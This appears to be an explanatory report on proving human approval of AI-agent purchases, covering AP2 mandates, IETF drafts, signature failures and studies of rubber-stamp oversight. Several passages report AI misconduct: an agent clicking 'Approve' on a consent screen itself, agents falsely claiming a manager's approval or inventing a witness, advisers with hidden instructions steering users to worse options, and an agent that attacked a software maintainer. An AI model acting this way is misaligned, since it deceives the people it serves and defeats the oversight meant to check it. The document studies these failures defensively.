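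The scheme fails if the agent answers every request for proof. The maker could ask for proof that the agent may pay €5,000, then €2,500 or €7,500 depending on the answer, and find the exact step after seven answers. The agent should reveal a statement only after both sides have agreed on a price, and only for that price. It also mustn't mention the budget in conversation, which a language model might do if the figure is in its instructions.

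A small business can achieve the same effect with a simpler method. After the agent has agreed on a price, the hotel's server issues a credential for €3,600 to this maker and nothing else. The server has to be online at that moment, but the maker doesn't need special software to interpret hidden statements. DeCock describes a similar principle for tokens that leave a company, in which the server removes internal details the partner doesn't need to see and passes on the rest.

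### Naming a private person

A credential that names the Hotel Miramar reveals little, because the hotel's name is already public. But if a woman sends an agent to ask ten shops about sofas, and every request carries her name or e-mail address, all ten shops have it before she has bought anything. They can contact her later, or combine their records to see what else she has been looking for. South and colleagues suggest that a delegation credential could also summarise the agent's goal, so that a service can direct it to the right place. A summary such as "furnishing a flat after a divorce" would be useful to a salesperson, but it would also disclose private information that the shop has no right to know.

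A pseudonym partly protects the privacy of the person an agent acts for. OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, lets a login provider give each service a different code for the same person. If a woman's agent is shopping for a sofa, one shop might receive the code 7Q4F for her and another K91B. Either shop can recognise her agent when it returns, or block it if it misbehaves, but the shops can't match their records by comparing codes. She gives her name and address only to the shop that delivers the sofa.

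The login provider still knows who she is and can see which shops her agent visits. South and colleagues mention this central record as a drawback of login providers, and it is one reason to let the agent present a verifiable credential directly. But if the agent shows ten shops the same signed credential, the identical signature identifies her as reliably as a name, so she needs a freshly signed copy for each shop.

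Agents can have pseudonyms too. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic engineer, gives each agent on a platform an opaque identifier. The platform never reassigns an identifier, so a shop that blocks one badly behaved agent won't later block a stranger's agent because it has the same identifier.

Businesses sometimes want to hide parts of a chain. The hotel may not want the furniture maker to know which sourcing company found the maker, in case the maker offers that company a commission. Prasad and colleagues define variants of their chain in which a recipient gets the whole list of agents, a selection, or only the current one. A maker that sees less of the chain has to rely more on a server's assurance that nobody in it exceeded their powers.

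A pseudonym poses more risk to the other side if no one can trace it. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, did not know who operated MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked him. If the agent had presented a pseudonym from a login provider, he would at least have known which company to ask a court to question. An untraceable credential would not have helped him find the operator. The furniture maker would be wise to ask an untraceable buyer for payment in advance, but a shop selling a sofa for immediate payment has little need to know who the buyer is.

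### A valid credential for an order nobody has seen

Suppose the manager consented on 1 June to furniture orders of up to €5,000. She told the agent to replace the broken chairs in the dining room. Six are broken, but on 20 June the agent misreads the inventory and orders 40. The furniture maker's system checks the signature, the customer, the agent, the limit and the expiry time, and every check passes. The access token may be only minutes old, because the server can renew it without her consenting again.

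The credential allowed the order because its limits are less specific than the manager's instruction. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as which accounts or how much money an agent can use, from limits on tasks. They recommend resource limits as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce them reliably. A language model can translate the user's instructions into such limits, which the user can then correct. But even a fair translation of what the manager wanted to allow, such as "furniture, up to €5,000", leaves out the condition "only if they are broken".

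Blackburn and colleagues, whose product has stricter controls than most, write that a software agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside the purpose for which it was given its powers, and that "within the granted band the agent acts with no human in the loop". Their system requires a person's approval only for actions beyond the agent's limits, such as paying someone new. A fully valid credential for an ordinary order may therefore indicate that no person was involved.

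The hotel could add more statements to the credential, such as "our bookkeeper reads all orders on Fridays". The signature would prove that the hotel made this statement and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the bookkeeper was at work last Friday. Showing that someone approved these particular chairs takes a different kind of record that is tied to the order itself.

A name in the credential can mislead. Some shops would put the manager under "sub" because she is the one who logged in. A sales clerk who opens the order for 40 chairs and sees the manager's name beside it could easily think the manager had signed it.

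## Proving that a person approved a particular action

To show that the manager approved these 40 chairs, the hotel needs a record that describes the order and carries a signature only she could have made. Payment companies have a reason to want such records, because cardholders sometimes contest purchases and someone then has to establish what they agreed to.

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for payments by AI agents. Its current rules, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, rely on mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase, while an open mandate states conditions that a later purchase must meet. Each purchase needs a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money.

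AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hidden text from manipulating a language model. Only conventional, predictable code may check a mandate. The Trusted Surface, the screen where the user gives consent, must also work without a language model.

### The manager signs the order

In "human present" mode, the chair order would go like this:

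1. The agent fills a basket in the furniture maker's web shop. The shop signs a checkout for 40 chairs at €90, €3,600 in all, to show that it will fulfil the order.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, so neither works for a different order.
3. The Trusted Surface, perhaps a wallet app on the manager's phone, shows her what the mandates contain. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the app signs both with her key.
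4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which supplies the hotel's payment details. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token, in some cases after consulting the card network.
5. The agent sends this token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the manager signed the current version of the order, then asks its payment processor to charge the card.
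6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary web checkout could often replace this procedure, since the manager has to look at the final order anyway. The mandates are more useful when she is away.

### The manager signs conditions

On 1 June, before going on holiday, the manager asks the agent to buy 40 dining chairs for at most €4,000 by 30 June. This is the "human not present" mode. The agent must repeat back what it thinks she wants, and the Trusted Surface then shows her two open mandates:

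- The open Checkout Mandate allows 40 chairs in any of three models, from any of five makers.
- The open Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to €4,000 from the hotel's card to one of those makers, and only for an order under this Checkout Mandate.

Both expire on 30 June. They also contain the agent's public key, so only this agent can use them. The manager approves them with her fingerprint and leaves.

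On 20 June the agent chooses the furniture maker's €90 chair. The shop signs a checkout as before, but this time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends them with the open mandates from 1 June, and the recipients check that the order meets the manager's conditions.

Conditions this specific could prevent the mistake in which an agent misread the inventory and ordered 40 chairs to replace six broken ones. If the manager had signed an open mandate for six chairs, the order for 40 would have failed, because AP2 requires the quantities to match exactly. But a mandate that limited only the price would have let the order through. The standard conditions cannot express "only if they are broken". Developers can define new conditions, but a recipient whose software does not recognise a condition has to treat it as unmet.

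AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation's example, a mandate to buy trainers for $199 lasts one hour. Finding the manager's chairs may take weeks, and the hotel's needs could change in that time while her consent remains valid.

### Who sees the €4,000 ceiling

When the manager is away, the parties check and learn different things:

| Party | What it checks | What it learns |
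|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | The order is the one it signed, and the manager's conditions allow this maker, this model and 40 chairs | She agreed to buy 40 chairs like these by 30 June |
| Credential provider and card network | The price, the maker and the card meet her conditions | The price and the €4,000 ceiling, but not what the hotel is buying |
| Payment processor | The payment belongs to this order | In the sample procedure, the price and the ceiling |

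The maker doesn't learn which four other makers or two other models the manager would have accepted. The agent reveals only the entries that apply to this order, and the others appear as hashes. The maker could still infer from the number of hashes how many alternatives she had, so AP2 lets the Trusted Surface add dummy hashes.

By design, the ceiling goes to the payment companies and not to the maker, who could use it to raise the price. This protection is incomplete because one company may play several roles in AP2. A shop that processes its own payments, for example, would also receive the Payment Mandate, which contains the ceiling.

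The payment token reaches the processor through the shop, which creates a less obvious gap. In AP2's sample procedure, the token includes the Payment Mandates, and a signature protects them from changes but does not hide their contents. Unless the token is encrypted or only refers to the mandates, the shop's software could read the €4,000.

The shop signs a price of €3,600 before it receives the token, which limits the harm from revealing the ceiling. To profit from the ceiling, the shop would have to refuse the order and quote a higher price, or remember the figure until the hotel next needs chairs.

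### What the signature discloses

In both modes, the maker receives a closed Checkout Mandate for the same 40 chairs at the same price. The manager approved this order if it was signed with her key, but only the conditions if it was signed with the agent's. The Checkout Mandate has no separate field for human approval, but the maker's software has to identify the signer to check the signature. A shop that uses AP2 therefore learns whether a person approved each order, although no law requires the buyer to disclose this.

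An earlier version of AP2 presented this information more openly. It described the Payment Mandate as a way to tell the card network and card issuer that an AI was involved and whether the user was present.

The workshop's owner benefits only if her software shows her the information. It could display "ordered by an agent under conditions the customer signed on 1 June", or check the mandates and show only "paid".

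The shop can also demand approval by answering the agent's signed order with an error message that brings the manager back to approve the exact purchase. AP2 suggests this for shops that are unsure whether they can meet the user's needs, for example because the user didn't name a specific product. A manufacturer that builds to order could require approval for every order above €1,000, but it would have to wait whenever a manager couldn't be reached, and it might lose some orders to less demanding competitors.

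How much the signature proves depends on who holds the key. If the manager has what AP2 calls a User Credential, a digital credential from an outside issuer that the shop trusts, her wallet signs with that credential's key. Under the alternative Trusted Agent Provider model, the company that provides the agent shows her the order, gets her consent and then signs with its own key.

In that model, the maker has only the company's word that a person approved. The company must prevent the agent from using the key without going through the Trusted Surface. If a bug let some orders skip it, their signatures would look like the others. A maker that has handled hundreds of orders from one provider may have some idea how reliable its signatures are, but a maker receiving its first order from that provider has to rely on the provider's reputation.

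### What mandates change in a dispute

If the hotel disowns the chairs after the maker has finished them, the mandates would probably affect the argument as follows:

- If the manager signed the exact order, the hotel can hardly claim that the agent acted without her.
- If she signed conditions and the order meets them, the hotel can show that she never saw these chairs, but also has to admit that she agreed in advance to chairs like them.
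- If her conditions allowed 40 chairs and the agent ordered 44, the maker's software should have refused the order. A maker that skipped the check is in a weak position.

These are guesses about what a card company or court would find persuasive, because AP2 leaves dispute resolution outside its scope. It defines how to check that the mandates and receipts belong together, but not who bears the loss, how long the parties must keep their records or how an investigator obtains them.

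The AP2 documentation suggests that a card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the customer's complaint. But the network normally receives only the Payment Mandate, so it would have to get the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent. The protocol has no automated way to request it. The maker should therefore keep every Checkout Mandate in its original form, including the details the agent revealed, because nobody can recompute the hashes without them.

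A mandate's signature proves which data the manager's key signed. Whether the screen showed her the same data depends on the Trusted Surface, so AP2's description of checked mandates as usable evidence of what the user saw is slightly too strong.

A valid mandate doesn't rule out a duplicate purchase either. If the agent orders 40 chairs from each of two makers at €3,600 per order, both orders are below €4,000, but the hotel owes €7,200. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the earlier attempt was rejected. It allows the payment companies to refuse overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. Each maker would see a valid order and have no way to know about the other order.

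### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

With version 0.2, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. According to AP2, two of the alliance's working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, will continue standardising it. Mastercard's related design, Verifiable Intent, is also meant to record what a user authorised an agent to do.

AP2 still seems to be at an early stage of practical use. Its sample agents work with simulated payment companies, and according to the documentation, purchases in the user's absence should arrive "in the near future". A furniture maker that wanted to join would need a web shop that can sign checkouts, but its payment processor could check the mandates. Most small firms will therefore probably wait until their suppliers offer both.

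The protocol also doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent. If the hotel's purchasing agent hires a freight agent, it can't just hand over the manager's signed conditions for the chairs.

### Approval of actions other than payments

Agents also take actions that don't go through a payment system. The hotel's agent might order on 30 days' credit by e-mail, accept a later delivery date or change the hotel's address in the maker's records. Three drafts submitted to the IETF deal with approval of actions in general.

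*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposes adding an "oversight" field to an agent's access token. The field lists actions that require human approval, such as "execute.payment", and can refer to the policy behind the requirement. If the agent requests one of these actions, the shop's server must refuse to complete it automatically. The server replies that approval is required, ideally with a link for requesting it.

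The agent can't remove the requirement, because the authorisation server signed the token. But the field carries only the "intent", as Cruz puts it, and the draft doesn't cover how a person gives approval. The maker learns that the hotel wants a person to approve payments, but the token contains no evidence that anyone approved this one.

The list can also miss an action. Cruz requires servers to match the names of permitted actions exactly, including capitalization. If the hotel requires approval for "execute.payment" and the shop calls an order on credit "orders.place", the order could go through without anyone's approval, and the workshop would start building.

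Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, proposes a token that does serve as evidence of approval. The approver's phone keeps a secret key in its secure hardware. When the hotel's agent wants to order, the phone displays the action in a fixed format, something like this:

```
order.place
item: oak dining chair
quantity: 40
total: EUR 3600.00
```

If the manager approves, the phone signs a hash of the action and a hash of the displayed text. The maker's server then computes both hashes from the order it is about to carry out and compares them with the signed hashes in the token. If the order is for 400 chairs, neither hash matches and the server must refuse it. A token can be used only once and expires quickly, after 60 seconds in the draft's example, so the manager has to be available when the agent is ready to order.

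The second hash lets the maker confirm which text the phone was supposed to display. Without it, according to Thallapelly, a system could show a person one action, compute the hash from another and still produce a token that passes.

Somebody has to enrol the manager's phone before this works. An enrolment service uses evidence from the phone's platform to check that the key is in secure hardware, and the furniture maker accepts only enrolled keys. This is reasonable effort for a hotel that orders furniture every month, but a lot for a customer who buys one table.

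Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which combines existing login standards for agents, addresses a weaker kind of approval. Many agent programs pause and show a prompt such as "Place this order?" in their own window. Under the draft, a click on that prompt does not count as authorisation by itself, and the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorisation server.

For example, the server could send a notification to the manager's phone, where she approves or denies the request. Kasselman and colleagues name an existing standard for this but say it fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task, so some design work remains.

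The shop learns of the manager's approval directly if it runs the authorisation server. If the hotel runs the server, the shop receives a token and has to trust the hotel that she approved. The rule does not require the token to show whether she has just confirmed the order or her earlier consent already covered it. The rule makes an approval harder to fake, but may leave the maker unable to see that there was one.

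The drafts differ in what they give the maker, and none is a finished standard:

| Draft | What the maker gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | A signed statement that certain actions need approval | One person's proposal; the latest version seen expired on 11 August 2026, and the IETF lists the draft as no longer active |
| Thallapelly | Proof that an enrolled device signed this action and its displayed text | One person's proposal; expires on 25 January 2027 |
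| Kasselman and colleagues | A token from a server that may have asked a person | Archived after a working group replaced it with its own version; the July text had an expiry date of 7 January 2027 |

A maker that built its ordering system around the oversight field today would be relying on an expired draft that nobody is advancing at the IETF. The draft could come back in a new version, and developers may use its ideas in the meantime.

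### Ways a proof of approval can fail

All of these designs depend on what happens between the screen and the person, even before the question of whether the person pays attention.

The confirmation screen may misstate what the person is signing. In an example from the AP2 documentation, where a customer buys a rabbit for $150, the agent's request to the wallet contains the text for the confirmation screen and, separately, the mandates to be signed. The Trusted Surface is supposed to show what the mandates contain, so a well-designed wallet would check that the text matches them. A wallet that skips this check could show the manager an order for 40 chairs while she signs one for 400.

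Thallapelly's design avoids this problem because it derives the displayed text from the action itself. But if that accurate text reads "item: HC-7741", the manager may still approve bar stools without realising it. Malicious software that controls the phone could also alter what she sees. The phone reports whether its software seems intact, and the maker must refuse the token unless the report is "clean". Thallapelly acknowledges that a fully compromised phone can also report "clean". The draft forbids the recipient to treat a valid token as proof that the person understood the action or legally consented to it.

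Sharing a device weakens the link between a signature and a person. A small hotel might keep its approval app on a tablet at the front desk, with a PIN that four employees know. The signature then shows only that someone with the tablet and PIN approved the chair order. Thallapelly describes the token as evidence that "a specific human" authorised an action, but the chair maker verifies the key of an enrolled device. This may not matter to the maker if it only wants to be paid, since the hotel chose to give its staff the tablet, but it should matter if the maker relied on the order having been checked by someone who knows how many chairs the dining room holds.

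An agent that controls a web browser can also click "Approve" itself. Suppose the manager is logged in to the authorisation server in the browser her agent is using. When the consent screen appears, the agent clicks "Approve", and the server issues a genuine grant that no person approved. This would technically satisfy the rule that a click must be backed by a grant.

A one-time code doesn't help if the server sends it to an e-mail account that the agent can read. A fingerprint on a separate phone is much better, because the agent can't supply one. AP2 requires developers to build the Trusted Surface so that it works without a language model, but an agent on the same computer could still press its buttons. To prevent that, developers also need a step that only a person can carry out.

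Finally, where nobody requires a signature, a false statement can pass for proof of approval. An agent can end its e-mail with "Our manager has approved this order" because someone at the hotel put that line in a template, or because the model made it up, as the model in the Philadelphia case made up a witness. The sentence is easy to write and looks the same whether or not it is true.

A maker that takes orders by e-mail can still ring the hotel, on a number it found for itself, and ask the manager to confirm the quantity and price. A five-minute call costs €3 if the employee's time costs €36 an hour. An order that the hotel disowns could cost the maker €1,600 if it can't recover its loss from the hotel. The calls pay for themselves if they prevent one such loss in about every 530 orders.

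## When a human approval means little

Suppose the furniture maker rings the hotel and the manager says, "Yes, I approved the 40 chairs." The maker can be fairly confident that the hotel owes it €3,600, because a careless approval commits the hotel as much as a careful one. But it can't conclude that anyone checked whether the hotel needs 40 chairs or only six, even if the manager signed the exact order.

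The manager's approval is stronger evidence that an order is correct when she catches more of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 orders, 20 of them wrong, and the manager never refuses a good one. If she approves everything, 2% of the orders that reach suppliers are wrong. If she catches 80% of the mistakes, 4 wrong orders remain among 984, or 0.4%. If she catches only 14%, 17 remain among 997, or 1.7%, and a supplier learns almost nothing from her approval.

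### What the manager needs

To catch the mistake in the chair order, the manager needs four things:

- **The relevant facts.** A screen that shows the maker, the price and the quantity leaves out the fact that only six chairs are broken.
- **Enough knowledge to interpret them.** Someone at head office may not realise that 40 chairs would refurnish the whole dining room.
- **Time** to compare the order with the inventory.
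- **The freedom to refuse** at a cost she can bear. She may approve a doubtful order if refusing it means missing her daily target or having no chairs for Saturday's wedding.

The request also has to reach the manager before the agent acts. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late". Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints were, while 37 clearly described how the system monitors and records actions. Companies may have checkpoints they don't publish, but a supplier usually can't look up whether the manager saw an order in time.

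*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers leave oversight almost entirely to users without giving them the means to do it. The user has to judge each request as an expert would, while remembering what the agent has already done and predicting what it will do next.

### How often people click "Approve"

Some of the best data on approval habits comes from programmers using Claude Code, which long asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

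Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

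The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check. A hotel manager might examine a request to spend €3,600 more carefully. Still, the drop over a session fits what programmers say about themselves. One participant in the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". A manager who approves three purchases a month probably has less of this problem.

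Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. A furniture maker that trusts "human approved" more than "passed an automated check" may be choosing the weaker safeguard. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic warned then that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

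### Mistakes that look fine

People also miss mistakes when they are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect, which causes no obvious failure. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked. Participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

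The hotel manager could easily do the same. She might confirm that 40 times €90 is €3,600 and that the maker is a real company, then approve the order in good faith without knowing how many chairs are broken.

Her judgement may also shift because the agent recommends the order. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell good cases from bad ones (sensitivity, or d′) from how readily they say yes (the criterion, or c). With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the sensitivity is:

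d′ = z(share of good orders approved) − z(share of bad orders approved)

Suppose the manager approves 80% of good orders and 20% of bad ones when she sees only the facts. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. If the agent's recommendation makes her more willing to approve, she might approve 91% of good orders and 37% of bad ones. Her d′ would still be about 1.68, so she is no better at telling good orders from bad, but nearly twice as many bad ones get through. In the experiment, seeing a recommendation likewise made participants more inclined to accept without improving their sensitivity. They were laypeople, so specialists may respond differently.

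### Whose judgement is it?

A randomised trial with specialists suggests that expertise offers limited protection. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports the trial in full, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises it. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to use Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. Participants estimated how much an advice programme had helped the farms, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

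Along the way, the participants faced four choices, such as how to measure productivity, and each had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent was told to make the best honest case for its option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

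Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a side they had already taken, they switched in 60% of cases. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

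Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial shows deference rather than a failure to catch errors. It is less clear how far the agent changed the final recommendation. The coin flip's direct effect on it was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's four assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory. They tested only one task, and they registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

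Deferring to the AI may even have been sensible. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it.

The furniture maker has little reason to care whether the manager preferred its chairs or merely accepted the agent's choice, but the difference matters much more to someone who applied for the receptionist's job. If the manager agrees with the agent's recommendation to reject the applicant, she could sincerely say that the decision was hers. The applicant would take this to mean that someone had weighed the application independently, which the trial gives good reason to doubt.

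The approver's impression of the agent doesn't help much either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took advice from AI systems. Some of the systems had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. In financial decisions, these systems shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful. If hidden text in a catalogue made the hotel's agent act against its owner's interests, the manager might approve the order and be pleased with the service.

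### Three hundred orders a day

A hotel chain might employ one person to approve purchases for all its hotels. If she receives 300 proposals in an eight-hour day and does nothing else, she has 96 seconds for each. She can read an order in that time, but she probably can't look up the inventory and ask the dining room staff how many chairs are broken. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check only 96 proposals a day and would have to approve or refuse the other 204 without checking them.

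Checking only some orders prevents only part of the harm. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market where a platform and its sellers exploit the weaknesses of shopping agents. When consumers ignored the agent's recommendation 10% to 20% of the time, the harm fell by 9% to 20%. At 30%, close to the approver's 96 out of 300, it fell by 34%. Real oversight would probably prevent less harm, because the simulated consumers always chose the best product when they overrode the agent.

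The approver would do better if software picked out the orders that need attention. Suppose it marks 20 as unusual, and she spends 30 seconds on each of the other 280. That takes 140 minutes and leaves 17 minutes for each unusual order. But the software has to flag the bad orders, and an order for 40 chairs, within the limit and from a regular supplier, would look routine.

Sorting of this kind has worked in computer security. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps analysts sort through the large numbers of e-mails that employees report as possible fraud. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. The agent's ordering of the e-mails and its explanations both contributed. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent,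 but the trial is a counterexample to the idea that people can't cope with a heavy workload.

At a larger scale, people review very little of what AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. Reviewing every flagged transcript, at five minutes each, would take more than 200 full-time employees. A company in this position could truthfully say that "people review flagged activity", and an outsider might assume that they review most of it.

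### Who takes the blame

If the chain's approver lets the wrong order through, the chain still owes the maker €3,600. But the internal record shows that she approved the order, so her employer may discipline or dismiss her, even though it gave her 96 seconds and no access to the inventory.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, can likewise absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

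A fatal crash in 2018 shows how difficult it can be to divide the blame. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she bears some of the blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works.

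A public "human approved" label could create more jobs like the chain approver's, for example if suppliers offered faster delivery for labelled orders. At €36 an hour, the approver costs the chain €288 a day, or 96 cents for each of 300 orders. A five-minute check would cost €3 per order. Unless suppliers can tell the difference, the chain has little reason to pay for the better check, and the 96-cent approval also gives it someone to blame. The EU's test for substantive review of published text excludes cursory approval, but no such test applies to a voluntary label on an order for chairs.

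Naming the approver does little for other people affected by the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shape an operator's judgement while the operator remains formally responsible, and that research on oversight usually focuses on the operator rather than the people affected. An applicant the hotel rejects may learn who signed the letter but not whether that person could have decided otherwise. The hotel should therefore disclose what its approver can do, for example that she can refuse any order without asking her boss.

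### When approval catches mistakes

People are better at catching an agent's mistakes when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. The Claude Code users who rarely refused individual commands rejected 39% of its plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that software developers did little monitoring while an agent worked, but did much of their oversight beforehand, when they set limits and planned the task with it.

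How people divide up the work also matters. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less.

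The 86% trial suggests that skill alone is not enough. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the computer. Among the 20 data-science professionals, the experts' advantage seems to have come from how they used their skill.

The manager could count the broken chairs in the dining room before she opens the agent's proposal. If she has written down "6", the 40 in the proposal will be hard to miss. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent itself could ask for the user's view before giving its own, or present the best argument for each option. Neither takes long for one order, but no one could do either 300 times a day.

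### Better things to disclose

The hotel chain could publish how long its approvers spend on each order. A median of four seconds would be strong evidence that they aren't reading the orders properly, but 96 seconds would be hard to interpret, because an approver might have read the order carefully or left it open while she did something else. A company could also raise the figure by disabling the "Approve" button for the first minute. An average also doesn't show how approvers divide their time. In the example with 20 unusual orders, the approver spends 30 seconds on most orders and 17 minutes on a few, which is probably better than spending 96 seconds on each.

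The share of proposals that approvers refuse is harder to interpret than it looks, because it depends on the agent as well as the person. Compare two hotels over 100 proposals:

| | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones refused | Refusal rate | Wrong orders among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a good agent | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0 of 99 |
| Hotel with a poor agent | 20 | 5 | 5% | 15 of 95, or 16% |

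The second hotel refuses five times as many proposals but sends out far worse orders. A hotel could also raise its refusal rate by having the agent propose absurd orders for the manager to refuse, or by refusing good orders and approving them an hour later. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of orders should still make a supplier suspicious.

The most informative figure is the share of planted mistakes that approvers catch. Airports test their staff this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The hotel chain could mix false proposals into the approver's queue, such as an order for 40 chairs when the inventory shows six broken, and make sure none of them can reach a supplier. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its study by changing only the text that testers saw.

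If an approver catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes, her score is 90%, but with so few tests her true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The chain could raise the score by planting obvious mistakes, such as 4,000 chairs for a 30-room hotel, by telling staff which morning the test is, or by publishing only its best month. An outside auditor should therefore choose the mistakes and the dates, base the mistakes on errors that agents have really made, and report results for the end of a shift as well as the beginning. Staff should know that tests happen, and the chain should not use the results to punish an approver who has 96 seconds per order.

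A small hotel that places five orders a month can't produce useful statistics on how often its manager catches mistakes, because planting 20 mistakes would take as many fake orders as the real ones it places in four months. It could instead tell the chair maker what the manager checked, for example, "I compared the quantity with the number of broken chairs." That statement alone proves little, but the maker can call before buying the timber and ask how many chairs are broken. If the answer doesn't match the quantity ordered, they have found a mistake.

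## How people respond when they learn what they are dealing with

A hotel that tells its suppliers an AI agent is ordering its chairs might get worse terms as a result. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people in the United States to test how much the AI label alone can worsen a bargainer's outcome.

Participants played online in groups of three and had 12 points to divide, worth up to £3.06 in all. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value with every second of delay. Each group played ten rounds. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and nobody knew which label the others saw for them.

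In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players shown as human. People made all the decisions for both under the same rules, so the gap came from what opponents believed about them.

About 71% of the loss to players labelled AI came from receiving smaller shares in the deals that included them. The rest came from being left out more often. They were in the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their first offer gave the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4.

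Some groups read that they might be playing with AI agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The second description is closer to the hotel's situation, because a person loses money if the agent gets a bad deal. Mentioning delegation barely reduced the gap, which was £0.148 a round with it and £0.160 without. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true reduction could be as large as £0.08, or half the gap.

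### Penalty, calibration and false reassurance

A supplier who reads "an AI agent sent this order and our manager approved it" could react in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- Calibration: the supplier relies on the order more or less heavily, in line with the real risk of a mistake.
- Penalty: the supplier treats the order worse because of the AI label, although the risk is the same.
- False reassurance: the supplier checks less because the notice mentions a person, although that person has not made the order safer.

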